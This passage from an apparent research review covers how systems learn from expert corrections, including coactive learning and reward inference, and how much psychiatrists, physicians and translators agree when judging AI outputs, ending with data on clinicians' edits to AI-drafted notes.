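The system describes each text by a list of numbers, such as how many wrong doses and how many headings it has, and presents the text with the highest weighted sum of these numbers. After each correction, it updates the weights by adding the post-edit's numbers and subtracting the draft's. If the doctor removed one wrong dose, the weight on wrong doses falls by one.

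Shivaswamy and Joachims assume that the user's real U is also a weighted sum of these numbers. They then prove a limit on *average regret*, the average gap in usefulness between the best text and the one that the system presented. After T rounds it is at most

(average slack) / α + 2R‖w*‖ / (α√T)

where R is the largest size that the lists of numbers can have and ‖w*‖ is the size of the user's real weights. The second part halves each time the number of corrections quadruples. If every correction closes a quarter of the gap, the system will eventually do almost as well as if someone had shown it the best texts. This is a strong result for such weak feedback.

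The first part of the bound shrinks only if the corrections get better. Suppose a draft is worth 40 points, the best version is worth 100, and α is 0.25. A correction then has to gain a quarter of the 60-point gap, or 15 points. If a doctor writes in the wrong lung and lowers the summary to 30 points, the correction falls 25 points short of that requirement, so its slack is 25. Signing the draft unread gains nothing and leaves a slack of 15. If one summary in ten has a slack of 25 and the rest have none, the average slack is 2.5. Dividing by α gives 10 points of regret that more data won't remove from the bound.

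Shivaswamy and Joachims point out that any correction, however bad, satisfies the definition with enough slack. The theorem would hold even for editors who deliberately made every draft worse, though the limit on regret would then be too high to be useful. So whether the corrections are right depends entirely on the slack, which the system can't calculate because it never observes U.

They could not tell from their model how often feedback really is an improvement, so they used records of 16 undergraduates who had answered ten questions with Google. They moved every result that a student had clicked to the top of the list. Five assessors had separately ranked the results for relevance, and by their rankings the new order was better for about 60% of the queries and worse for about 10%. In most of the remaining cases, the order hadn't changed because the student had clicked only the top result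 or nothing. The pattern also held for students who had unknowingly received Google's top ten results in reverse order. These results are encouraging for clicks, but a doctor who names the wrong lung may never learn of the mistake, whereas a student looking for a web page soon finds out whether a link was useful.

Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli (2014), in *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving*, extended the approach to experts who can make only small, local improvements, and measured success by how little effort the expert has to spend over time. In the third case, a system could do well on that measure by adopting the doctors' outdated advice.

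### Corrections as evidence about a goal

The methods so far compare texts. A learner can also ask what goal would have led someone to make a given correction. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, developed this idea for robots, which people correct by pushing an arm aside, giving an instruction or pressing the off switch. They treat each of these as a choice from a set of options, and they translate every option into what the robot would do as a result, so that a push and an instruction are comparable. If r is the reward, a number for how well an outcome serves the person's goal, the probability that the person chooses option c is

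exp( β r(c) ) / Σ exp( β r(c′) )

where the sum runs over all the options c′. Here β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At zero the choice is random, and as β grows the best option becomes almost certain. The learner starts with several possible goals and shifts its belief towards those that make the observed choice more probable.

What the learner can infer depends on which options the expert had. The doctor left "No known drug allergies" in the summary of a man who had reacted to penicillin. The learner considers two goals she might have, one under which listing the allergy is worth 2 points and one under which it is worth nothing. If she could have either added the allergy or left it out, and β is 1, she would leave it out 12% of the time under the first goal and 50% under the second. Her omission is then 4.2 to 1 evidence that she doesn't care about allergies. But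 if the allergy list was behind a tab she never opened, adding the allergy wasn't one of her options. She would have left it out under either goal, so the omission doesn't help the learner tell which goal she has.

Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner may guess wrongly which options the expert had, since nobody observes them. The mistake compounds when the learner combines several corrections by multiplying their probabilities, which is valid only if the corrections are independent once the goal is fixed. If three doctors with the same screen all missed the allergy, the learner would count that as 74 to 1 evidence that the hospital doesn't want allergies listed.

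A more cautious learner can assume that the doctor chose between two options, the draft and her edited version. Jeon and colleagues describe the equivalent for robots, in which a person supplies an improved path and the learner concludes only that it is better than the original. A learner that does this infers nothing from what the doctor left unchanged, but it also learns less from each edit.

### When the real goal is missing from the list

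A learner can only shift its belief among the goals it is considering. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, studied what happens when the right goal isn't among them. In their example, a robot arm carries a cup past a woman, who pushes the arm away because it's too close to her. The robot's possible goals include height above the table but not distance from people. Her push happens to bring the arm slightly closer to the table, so the robot concludes that she wants it lower.

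They proposed that the robot check how efficient the push was. If she had wanted the cup lower, she would have pushed straight down. The robot calculates the smallest push, u*, that would have produced the same change in height, compares it with the actual push, u, and estimates

β = k / [ 2( ‖u‖² − ‖u*‖² ) ]

where k is the number of directions in which the person can apply force. A push that wastes little effort gives a high β, and the robot learns from it. A mostly sideways push gives a low β, and the robot largely ignores it.

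Bobu and colleagues tested this with 12 people who corrected a robot arm in four household tasks. When people corrected something outside the robot's list of goals, the cautious robot behaved significantly more like they wanted than a robot that learned from every push. When the correction was on the list, there was no significant difference, so the caution did little harm. A later paper, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), stresses that the method reduces wrong learning but can't teach the robot the right goal.

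The same problem can arise with text. If a learner's list contains only matters of style, it will interpret "hyponatremia", which the doctor wrote for the billing office, as a preference for medical language. A check on efficiency might catch this, since a doctor with that preference would probably have changed the other lay terms too. But it wouldn't catch a misreading of the wrong-lung correction, because replacing "left" with "right" is the most efficient way to correct the pneumonia's location and would look entirely deliberate. Bobu and colleagues also had to calibrate their check on pushes whose purpose they knew because they had told participants what to correct, and a log of ordinary edits doesn't include that information.

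### Why behaviour alone is not enough

A better model of human error might solve these problems, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no learner can find the right one from behaviour alone. They split a person into a *reward*, which represents what she wants, and a *planner*, which turns wants into actions and contains all her skill, biases and false beliefs. We observe only the behaviour that the two produce together, and for any reward, some planner would produce exactly that behaviour.

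Suppose we knew everything the doctor would do with every possible draft. At least four explanations would fit perfectly:

- She wants accurate summaries, but she tires, misses things and believes an outdated rule about surgery.
- She wants exactly what she writes, including the wrong lung, and never makes a mistake.
- She wants nothing, and edits from habit.
- She wants inaccurate summaries, and is so bad at getting what she wants that she usually makes them accurate.

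More observation can't decide between these explanations, because they all predict the same behaviour in every situation. Scientists usually respond to this problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, but this measure favours the wrong explanations. The second and third require little more than a copy of her behaviour, while the first must also specify which of her actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. The fourth is the first with two minus signs added, so it's about as simple as the first.

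They prove that the bad explanations are simple, but they argue only informally that the sensible one is more complex. For example, they point out that no one has yet found a simple rule for separating people's wants from their errors. They also have to assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could express the sensible explanation in a single character. The learner still has a problem despite these gaps, because even if the first and fourth explanations were equally simple, it couldn't tell what the doctor wants from the opposite.

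People nevertheless judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable. A learner would need some too. A developer working with correction logs usually has one already. The hospital wants summaries that match the chart, so nobody has to infer this from the doctor's edits. The argument is stronger when experts help set the standard, such as how warm a counsellor's reply should be, because there is then much less to compare their behaviour with.

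### Adding assumptions and evidence

One response is to build in what psychologists already know about human error. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work from 2015 that infers people's preferences together with specific biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) finds that, under certain conditions, small errors in the model of the person cause only small errors in the inferred reward. A known bias can even make preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person near a hole, with a reward on either side of it. A rational person walks away whichever reward is larger, so her choice doesn't show which one she prefers. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward she prefers.

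*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) sets β for each judgment according to the bias that a language model detects in it. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) This improved the learned rewards even when detection was imperfect. The paper also warns of paternalism, because the language model overrules preferences that people explicitly stated. A lower β would help only partly with the outdated advice. The doctors' edits would get less weight but would still count as evidence for the wrong answer. To reverse them, the learner would need the information that the doctors' belief is false, which comes from the guideline.

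*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still learning but whose average loss from bad choices eventually disappears. Even though their mistakes fade with experience, their behaviour in general reveals only the option they like best in each situation, not how they rank the rest. A developer needs that ranking to know whether an expert considers a wrong dose worse than a missing heading.

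Testing people in chosen situations can help more than watching them. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) notes that a biased user in one environment can behave exactly like an unbiased user in another where the rewards have a different scale, which is a reason to intervene and see what changes. Armstrong and Mindermann give a similar example from poker. Alice has a very strong hand and matches Bob's bet. She may want to win money and be judging by her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is even stronger. We could find out by watching what she does when she knows his cards, but only if we assume that she will then do what gets her what she wants. An intervention still produces only behaviour, and interpreting that behaviour requires an assumption about the planner.

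Outcomes provide evidence that doesn't come from the expert's judgment. If a later scan shows pneumonia in the left lung, the doctor's change was wrong, whatever she wanted. Outcomes can also help separate goals from beliefs. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes earlier methods that allow for people being wrong about what their actions will lead to. If patients who stop the drug do worse, a doctor who wants them to recover must have been mistaken. Someone still has to decide which outcomes matter and over what period. A record also usually shows the result of only one decision. When a doctor overrides advice to send a patient home, nobody sees how the patient would have done at home.

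The last kind of evidence is the expert's explanation. *Coactive Critiquing* (2016) extends the method of Shivaswamy and Joachims by letting users criticize a result as well as improve it, so that the system can add qualities missing from its list. The comment "too close to me" would have given the robot the information it needed. An explanation can also expose a false belief. If the doctor changes "continue" to "stop" and writes "stop before surgery, per guideline", a pharmacist can look up the guideline. From the change alone, the pharmacist wouldn't know to check it.

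Explanations are also human behavior, with their own biases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments in which the order of questions changed what people said about their values, and others in which hearing an argument changed some people's minds about which choice was rational. So an explanation is most useful when it contains a claim that someone can check.

If several goals still fit all the evidence, the learner doesn't have to pick one. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose choosing the action that does best under the least favourable of the remaining goals. With the drug, that might mean leaving the line blank and asking a pharmacist. The method must start from a short list of goals. If every reward remains possible, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, anything the learner does will have at least half the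 maximum possible regret under some reward.

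## How far experts agree about the same output

If several experts judge the same draft independently, a developer can begin to separate problems with the draft from differences between the experts. Researchers have tried this with psychiatrists, physicians, translators and professionals in dozens of other occupations. The experts usually agree more than chance would predict, but often only slightly more.

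### Three measures of agreement

Suppose two psychiatrists score four chatbot replies from 1, the worst, to 5, the best.

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Second psychiatrist | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Two psychiatrists rank the same AI replies in the same order, but the second always scores them two points lower. How well they agree depends on whether the measure compares rankings or exact scores.

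*Cohen's kappa* compares how often two judges give the same verdict with how often they would do so by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. These psychiatrists never give a reply the same score, so their observed agreement is 0. The only score they both use is 3, which each gives to a quarter of the replies, so chance would produce a match on one reply in 16. Kappa is therefore (0 − 0.0625) / 0.9375, or −0.07. Basic kappa treats a one-point difference and a four-point difference as equally bad, so it suits categories better than scores.

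*Krippendorff's alpha* allows for the size of each disagreement and works with any number of judges:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For numerical scores, disagreement is the average squared difference. The two scores for each reply differ by 2, so the observed disagreement is 4. Two scores drawn at random from all eight would have an average squared difference of 3.43. Alpha is 1 − 4/3.43, or −0.17.

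The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies, rather than from differences between the judges or leftover error. Here the variance between replies is 0.67 and the variance between judges is 2, with no leftover error, so the ICC is 0.67/2.67, or 0.25. This version counts a difference in strictness as disagreement, but another version ignores strictness and would give the pair a perfect 1. Both versions also depend on how much the replies differ in quality. If all four had been equally good, the ICC would have been zero however small the gap between the judges.

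A negative alpha means that two scores for the same reply differ more than two scores picked at random do. These two psychiatrists rank the replies identically, but one is so much stricter than the other that alpha falls below zero. Judges who rank replies in opposite orders can also produce a negative alpha.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to score 360 chatbot replies to messages about mental health. The researchers wrote the messages, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the person described it. The messages covered ten risks, such as supporting suicidal thoughts, colluding with delusions, or punishing behaviour typical of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each wrote 90 of the replies.

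The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together going through the scoring guide and practising on other examples. They then worked alone, without knowing which model had written which reply, and scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors.

| Factor | ICC | Alpha | Mean score, A | Mean score, B | Mean score, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
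| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

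Every factor had an ICC below 0.40, which a common guideline rates as poor. The ICC for all the scores together was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation in scores reflected differences between the replies.

Agreement was worst on boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply states the limits of an AI and says when to seek professional help. Psychiatrist C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, including 163 of the 170 that A gave a 4. Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative alpha as showing that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. But the ICC for this factor is slightly positive, which suggests that the psychiatrists differed in strictness, as in the example above.

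The researchers then interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. C had given high marks on boundaries only to replies that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional. A had required only that a reply not claim to be therapy and that it suggest professional help. More broadly, A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone. B cared most about whether it would lead the person to seek help, because someone who gets a safe but cold reply may close the chat and not try again. C stressed cultural context, since a reply that suits one community may be wrong for another. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed because they hold different and defensible clinical philosophies, and that more practice with the scoring guide would not remove these differences.

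The interviews support this conclusion for boundaries, although the scoring guide probably made the disagreement worse. It reserves a 4 for replies with a "clear role statement" and describes a 2 as having no disclaimer and overstepping into diagnosis or treatment plans. A reply that has no disclaimer, makes no diagnosis and recommends a therapist fits neither description, so each psychiatrist had to decide whether the missing disclaimer mattered more than the lack of overstepping. Separate questions about whether the reply says it comes from an AI and whether it oversteps would probably have increased agreement about what the reply contains, but the psychiatrists would still have disagreed about whether a disclaimer is necessary.

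Jafari and colleagues also misread their own harm scale. C gave the highest scores of the three raters, and a 5 means no harm, so C found the replies the least harmful. They report that C found them the most harmful, and treat this as part of C's general strictness. C seems to have thought the replies were safe but poor at empathy and at stating their limits, which is a more specific complaint than general strictness.

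### Disagreement about suicide and self-harm

Jafari and colleagues report the most disagreement on suicide and self-harm, where mistakes are most serious, although their figure for hallucinations is marginally higher. They measured disagreement by how far the three scores lay from their average. This distance was 0.602 points for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations, 0.598 for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD.

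The difference between suicide and ADHD is only 0.14 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.26. Ten categories make 45 possible pairs, so a p-value of 0.02 for one pair is modest evidence unless the researchers had chosen that pair in advance. The individual replies are stronger evidence, because seven of the ten that psychiatrists disagreed about most concerned suicide or self-harm, including the top six.

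Three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, are too few to show how common these disagreements are. Only one psychiatrist represented each philosophy, so the researchers could not separate its effect from that of other differences between them. For example, A had practised for four years with children and adolescents, and B for 13 years with adults. They scored each reply only once, so some of the apparent disagreement may come from psychiatrists whose own scores would vary from week to week. Most of the replies were also fairly good, and this narrower range of quality lowers the ICC.

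The psychiatrists also judged isolated replies, with no history and no patient present. B pointed out that each rater has to imagine who is receiving the reply and may imagine a different person. A longer conversation would remove some of this uncertainty, but it would also give the raters more to disagree about. Results from one model may not carry over to another. GPT-5's replies caused the most disagreement about boundaries, while Grok-4's caused the most about empathy. Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof and say that other panels need to replicate it.

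### Physicians, professionals and translators

OpenAI's HealthBench gives a much larger sample from a simpler task. Physicians read a reply to a medical question and say whether it meets a given criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 of these yes-or-no verdicts from 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 cases, nearly all judged by exactly two physicians. They said yes 77% of the time, so two physicians answering at random at that rate would agree in 65% of cases. Their actual agreement gives a kappa of about 0.36. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, OpenAI's own paper reports 55% to 75% agreement between physicians, and similar agreement between physicians and an automated grader.

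Individual strictness mattered much less here than among the psychiatrists. Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, perhaps because a yes-or-no question about one criterion leaves less room for differences in strictness than a five-point scale for empathy. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the other 81.8% to disagreements about particular cases and to inconsistency. But their statistical model has no term for the individual case, so this share must also include differences in whether the replies met the criterion.

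Their most useful result is that judges disagreed more often when a question lacked context or was ambiguously worded. They disagreed in 28.0% of cases on medical questions that a separate group of physicians had labelled this way, compared with 13.2% on questions with no uncertainty and 13.4% on questions that medicine itself has not settled. This makes sense, since two physicians can both recognize that a question is open and that the reply admits it, but if a detail is missing, each may fill it in differently, as the psychiatrists did when they imagined a patient. However, these labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so supplying the missing details would leave most of the disagreement in place.

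Experts who can see all the relevant material still disagree. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on work from 44 occupations, such as legal documents and slide decks. Experts in each field compared unlabelled pieces of work, spending over an hour on each comparison on average, and agreed with one another 71% of the time. An automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. If ties were not allowed, chance agreement would be 50%, and 71% would mean a kappa of 0.42. Experts could call a tie, so this is only a rough conversion. Some of the agreement may also have nothing to do with quality, because experts could sometimes guess from a piece's style which model had written it, and Grok occasionally gave its own name.

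Business proposals leave even more to the judge's discretion. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) uses scores from nine experts on product ideas that AI systems generated from patents. The paper doesn't report how well the experts agreed with one another, but it does test how well a small language model could match each one. Before any training, the model gave exactly the same score as one expert 34% of the time and as another only 2%. After the researchers adjusted the model with examples from each expert, it matched the experts 36% of the time on technical validity and 4% on innovativeness. Random guessing would match more than 4% of the time even on a ten-point scale, so the model probably used the innovativeness scale differently from the experts.

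Raw agreement between translators can be misleading. Vela, Pal and colleagues (2019), in *Improving CAT Tools in the Translation Workflow*, gave three professionals the same 100 English sentences to put into German. They could edit a machine translation, edit a match from a database of past translations, or start from scratch. All three preferred the machine translation, choosing it for between 74 and 85 of the sentences, so they would have matched on 65% to 71% of sentences by chance. The kappas for their choices, which correct for chance agreement, were only 0.05 to 0.20. They agreed better on how many edits to make, with kappas of 0.26 to 0.49, though two translators can make the same number of edits and change different words. Doctors also differ in how heavily they edit.

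Annotators who mark errors in translations agree more on whether a sentence contains an error than on which errors it contains. In *Quantitative Fine-Grained Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems* (2018), which covers English-to-Croatian translation, the kappas were 0.51 to 0.80 for whether a sentence contained any error and 0.44 to 0.56 for which errors it contained. *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (2024) reports sentence-level kappas from 0.26 to 0.54, depending on the languages. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), one professional often marked passages as awkward in style, while another rarely used that category.

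Experts agree most when the question is narrow, they have the information they need and the answer isn't borderline. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies agreed in 75% of cases overall but in only 48% of those with atypia, the borderline category between benign and cancerous tissue.

### The same judge twice

Experts may disagree because they apply different standards, or because each applies a standard inconsistently. Researchers can help distinguish the two by having each expert score the same outputs twice. If two experts share a standard and each one's scores correlate at 0.5 with her own earlier scores, their scores should also correlate with each other at about 0.5. Only a much lower correlation between the two experts would suggest that their standards differ.

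The few results for experts suggest that unevenness matters. In another study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists read the same biopsies twice, and for atypia they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Lin and colleagues asked their experts to score some proposals again after about three months. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. Lin and colleagues don't say how many proposals were rescored, and the percentages could come from as few as eight scores, so the exact figure means little.

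Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for inconsistency in two public collections of ratings on 100-point scales. They don't describe the raters as experts. In the first, PRISM, they found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges, with both exchanges in each pair rated by the same person. In 136 of these pairs, or 20%, the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with the same greeting three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100.

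In the second collection, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful various requests were. Ghafouri and colleagues report that 36% of paired ratings differed by at least 15 points. This overstates the inconsistency because, in four of the seven pairs of requests, the researchers thought one request was more harmful than the other. For the three pairs they considered equivalent, 29% of paired ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

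Ghafouri and colleagues offer two main explanations for why people rate the same output differently the second time. Sometimes people have no opinion and answer only because someone asked, which survey researchers call a *non-attitude*. The ratings of the greeting are an example. Sometimes they form an opinion on the spot, and it depends on what they happen to notice. One person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of 44 repeated ratings to non-attitudes and 14 to opinions formed on the spot. They chose those 44 because the scores clashed, so the counts don't show how common either problem is among ratings in general.

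They also found that the more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters rated requests 13 points more harmful on average. Filtering out the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. So inconsistency doesn't simply cancel out, but the filtered verdicts aren't necessarily better, because someone who gives every request 100 is perfectly consistent. Psychiatrist C, who gave 92% of the replies the same score for boundaries, would probably pass any consistency check. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that such checks can't catch a person who steadily applies an unusual interpretation, and they leave open whether filtering would improve a trained model.

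Consistency also depends on how people make the judgment. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) reports that annotators mark the errors shared by two translations of a sentence more consistently when they see the translations side by side than when they mark each one separately. This is a reason to show an expert both versions when the aim is to compare them.

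### Averages and votes

Most developers need one verdict per output, and averaging is the obvious way to get it. If the experts' errors are independent, they tend to cancel out. When one expert's scores have reliability r, measured by the ICC, the average of k experts has reliability

k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

In the study by Jafari and colleagues, averaging the psychiatrists' ratings raised the overall ICC from 0.27 to 0.53. By the same formula, averaging ratings from nine psychiatrists would raise it to 0.75, which is excellent under the usual guideline. Ratings of boundaries would need 32 psychiatrists to reach that level. The formula assumes that the extra psychiatrists come from the same population. It predicts how closely a second panel's averages would match the first's, but not whether either panel is right.

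Averaging also works well when experts differ in strictness. In the example at the start of this section, the two psychiatrists' scores had a negative alpha, but their averages are 2, 3, 3 and 4, which keeps the order they both chose. That is enough for a developer who only needs to know which reply is better. A developer who needs to know whether a reply is safe enough to send still has to choose a pass mark, and the two psychiatrists would disagree about it.

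Averaging scores becomes a problem when the experts want different things. On boundaries, psychiatrist A's 4 and psychiatrist C's 2 average to 3, which the scoring guide describes as a reply with a partial disclaimer that is still somewhat over-directive. Neither psychiatrist saw the reply that way. Training on such averages can favour a reply that nobody wants. In an invented case, someone writes to a chatbot about suicidal thoughts. One psychiatrist cares most about keeping the person talking, and another insists that the chatbot state its limits. Neither would approve a reply that scores below 4.

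| Reply | First psychiatrist | Second psychiatrist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and specific, but never says it comes from an AI | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| A long statement of its limits, then a crisis number | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| "I'm not a doctor", some stock sympathy, general advice | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The third reply has the highest average, so training would push the model towards it, although both psychiatrists would reject it. Suppose a third psychiatrist, who mainly wants to avoid direct harm, gives the replies 4, 4 and 3. All three averages become 3. Under a *majority vote* on whether to approve each reply, the first two pass and the third fails, which is an improvement. But each approved reply got the lowest possible score from one of the psychiatrists, and the training data would not record those objections.

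Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging is a policy choice, because it decides which mistakes the system makes and who suffers from them. They're right, but relying on a single expert is also a policy choice, and an average at least limits how far one unusual psychiatrist can move the result. Averaging looks more reasonable for HealthBench, where individual physicians differ little in overall strictness. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that if someone prefers one answer in 75% of contexts, a developer can defensibly treat this as a weak preference and train on it.

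### Discussion, weights and separate models

*Adjudication*, in which experts discuss their differences and settle on one answer, can clear up simple mistakes. Jafari and colleagues doubt it would have helped their psychiatrists, who had already practised together and still disagreed about what a good reply is. More discussion might have produced agreement only because somebody gave up a reasonable position.

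*Reliability weighting* gives some experts more say than others. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, assume that each pair of outputs has a true preference that nobody observes. Their method guesses the true preferences from the votes, estimates how often each annotator votes for them, uses these estimates to improve the guesses, and repeats until little changes. Suppose an annotator with an estimated accuracy of 90% prefers output A and two with 60% prefer B. If A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds in favour of A are

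(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6)² = 4 to 1

so the one good annotator outvotes the other two. The method also gives less weight in training to pairs on which reliable annotators disagree, though an evenly split pair keeps a weight of 0.5, and a unanimous pair gets at most 1.

On a collection of 10,461 comparisons from 227 annotators, the method raised the share of pairs it treated as ties, and therefore dropped, from 12% to 29%. One model trained with DPO on the remaining pairs won 46.6% of its comparisons on a standard benchmark, up from 43.7% with ordinary voting. Most gains were this size or smaller, and a few results got slightly worse. The method also helped on a second collection that doesn't identify its annotators, where each rating's position in the list was used in place of the annotator's identity. This suggests that some of the benefit may come from dropping contested pairs rather than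 from knowing which annotators to trust.

The method has no outside measure of accuracy, so it rates annotators largely by how consistent they are with one another. If most of them share a mistake, the one who is right will look unreliable. The method would also give almost no weight to psychiatrist C's scores on boundaries, because an expert who gives a 2 whatever the others think provides no evidence about which reply is better. The developer would then never learn that C thought nearly every reply was missing something important.

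The remaining option is to model each expert separately, so that the system predicts what each would say and shows where they disagree. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to declare their clinical philosophy before they start. A crisis line could then give more weight to experts whose approach suits its callers. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot doesn't know who will use it next, and so has no obvious philosophy to choose.

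It's also hard to build such models. Lin and colleagues tried several methods, and the best one for each expert matched that expert's exact score between 23% and 46% of the time. In one method, adding the expert's description of her criteria made the match worse for seven of the nine experts. Experts may be unable to put their standards fully into words, or may have described them differently months after scoring. The small model or the editing technique could also be the cause. Either way, what experts say about their standards may be a poor guide to how they score, which is also a reason to be cautious about the psychiatrists' interviews.

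Jafari and colleagues also recommend sending the most contested cases to a person. A developer would first have to identify those cases. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict where physicians would disagree, using features such as the length of the reply and the wording of the criterion. Given one case that had split the physicians and one that had not, their best model picked out the case that had split them 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For now, the only dependable way to find out whether experts disagree about a reply is to ask more than one of them.

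## What experts change in deployed systems, and why

In ordinary use, only one expert usually sees each draft, so a developer can't compare several experts' judgments of the same text. But deployed systems produce far more drafts than any panel could judge, and experts edit them as part of their real work. Most of the evidence comes from doctors' notes, with useful contrasts from translation and fiction.

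### Edits to clinical notes at Irvine

The 73 clinicians in Guo and colleagues' Irvine sample inserted, deleted or replaced words in 1,804 places across 200 notes drafted by ambient scribes. The researchers grouped these changes into 713 *edit units*, each the shortest run of whole sentences that contained a change. Eight coders then marked the kinds of information changed in each unit. A unit could receive several codes, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

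| What changed | Share of edit units | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% | "EEG not done" → deleted |
| Symptoms | 30.3% | "Cramping" → "Cramping at night" |
| Medication | 27.3% | "Keppra one pump BID" → "Keppra 500 mg BID" |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% | "epilepsy" → "refractory focal epilepsy" |
| Medical history | 18.9% | (nothing) → an earlier visit to a kidney specialist |
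| Social circumstances | 17.8% | (nothing) → "lives with spouse" |
| Name, age and similar details | 8.8% | Misspelled name → correct name |
| Lay or medical wording | 7.2% | "pain" → "myalgia" |
| Abbreviations | 4.5% | "right arm" → "R arm" |
| Certainty | 4.1% | "due to" → "likely due to" |
| Politeness | 3.1% | (nothing) → a line saying it was a pleasure to see the patient |

The two codes for terminology together account for 11.6% and the two for style for 7.2%, so edits to clinical content are much more common. Not all edits to clinical content correct errors, however. The Keppra edit probably does, because this epilepsy drug usually comes as tablets or liquid and isn't dosed in pumps. But the change to "refractory focal epilepsy" made a true statement more specific, since a patient with that condition does have epilepsy. The deletion of the line about the EEG, a recording of the brain's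 electrical activity, is harder to interpret. The clinician may have deleted it because the test had taken place, because it didn't matter, or because the chart already mentioned it.

The coding scheme also puts some matters of taste under clinical content. It has no code for shortening or reorganizing a note, although Guo and colleagues list this among the five main patterns they saw. If a clinician deletes a sentence that repeats a prescription, the edit can only be coded as a medication change. Replacing the brand name Lexapro with its generic name, escitalopram, fits the same code, although the drug is the same. Conversely, the scheme counts "likely due to" as style, even though it weakens a claim about the cause of the patient's illness. The researchers also describe a change from "a disintegrating disc" to "a bulging disc" as putting lay language into standard terms. But a disc can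 bulge without disintegrating, so the clinician may have changed the finding.

The coders often disagreed. Their average kappa was 0.568, which Guo and colleagues call moderate, and they settled their differences by discussion, so another team could reasonably arrive at somewhat different percentages. Seven of the eight coders were PhD students, and the other was training as both a doctor and a researcher. They classified what kind of information had changed but did not judge whether each change was correct, which would have been harder.

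### The reasons clinicians give

The text of an edit doesn't show why a clinician made it, so the same team interviewed 30 Irvine clinicians, half in primary care and half in other specialties (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*). In sessions of about 45 minutes, the clinicians described their own habits and discussed examples of real edits.

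| Reason for editing | Primary care clinicians (of 15) | Specialists (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the record accurate | 11 | 6 |
| Adding specialty detail and missing information | 12 | 13 |
| Meeting billing, legal and evidential standards | 12 | 13 |
| Making the note professional and quick to read | 13 | 13 |

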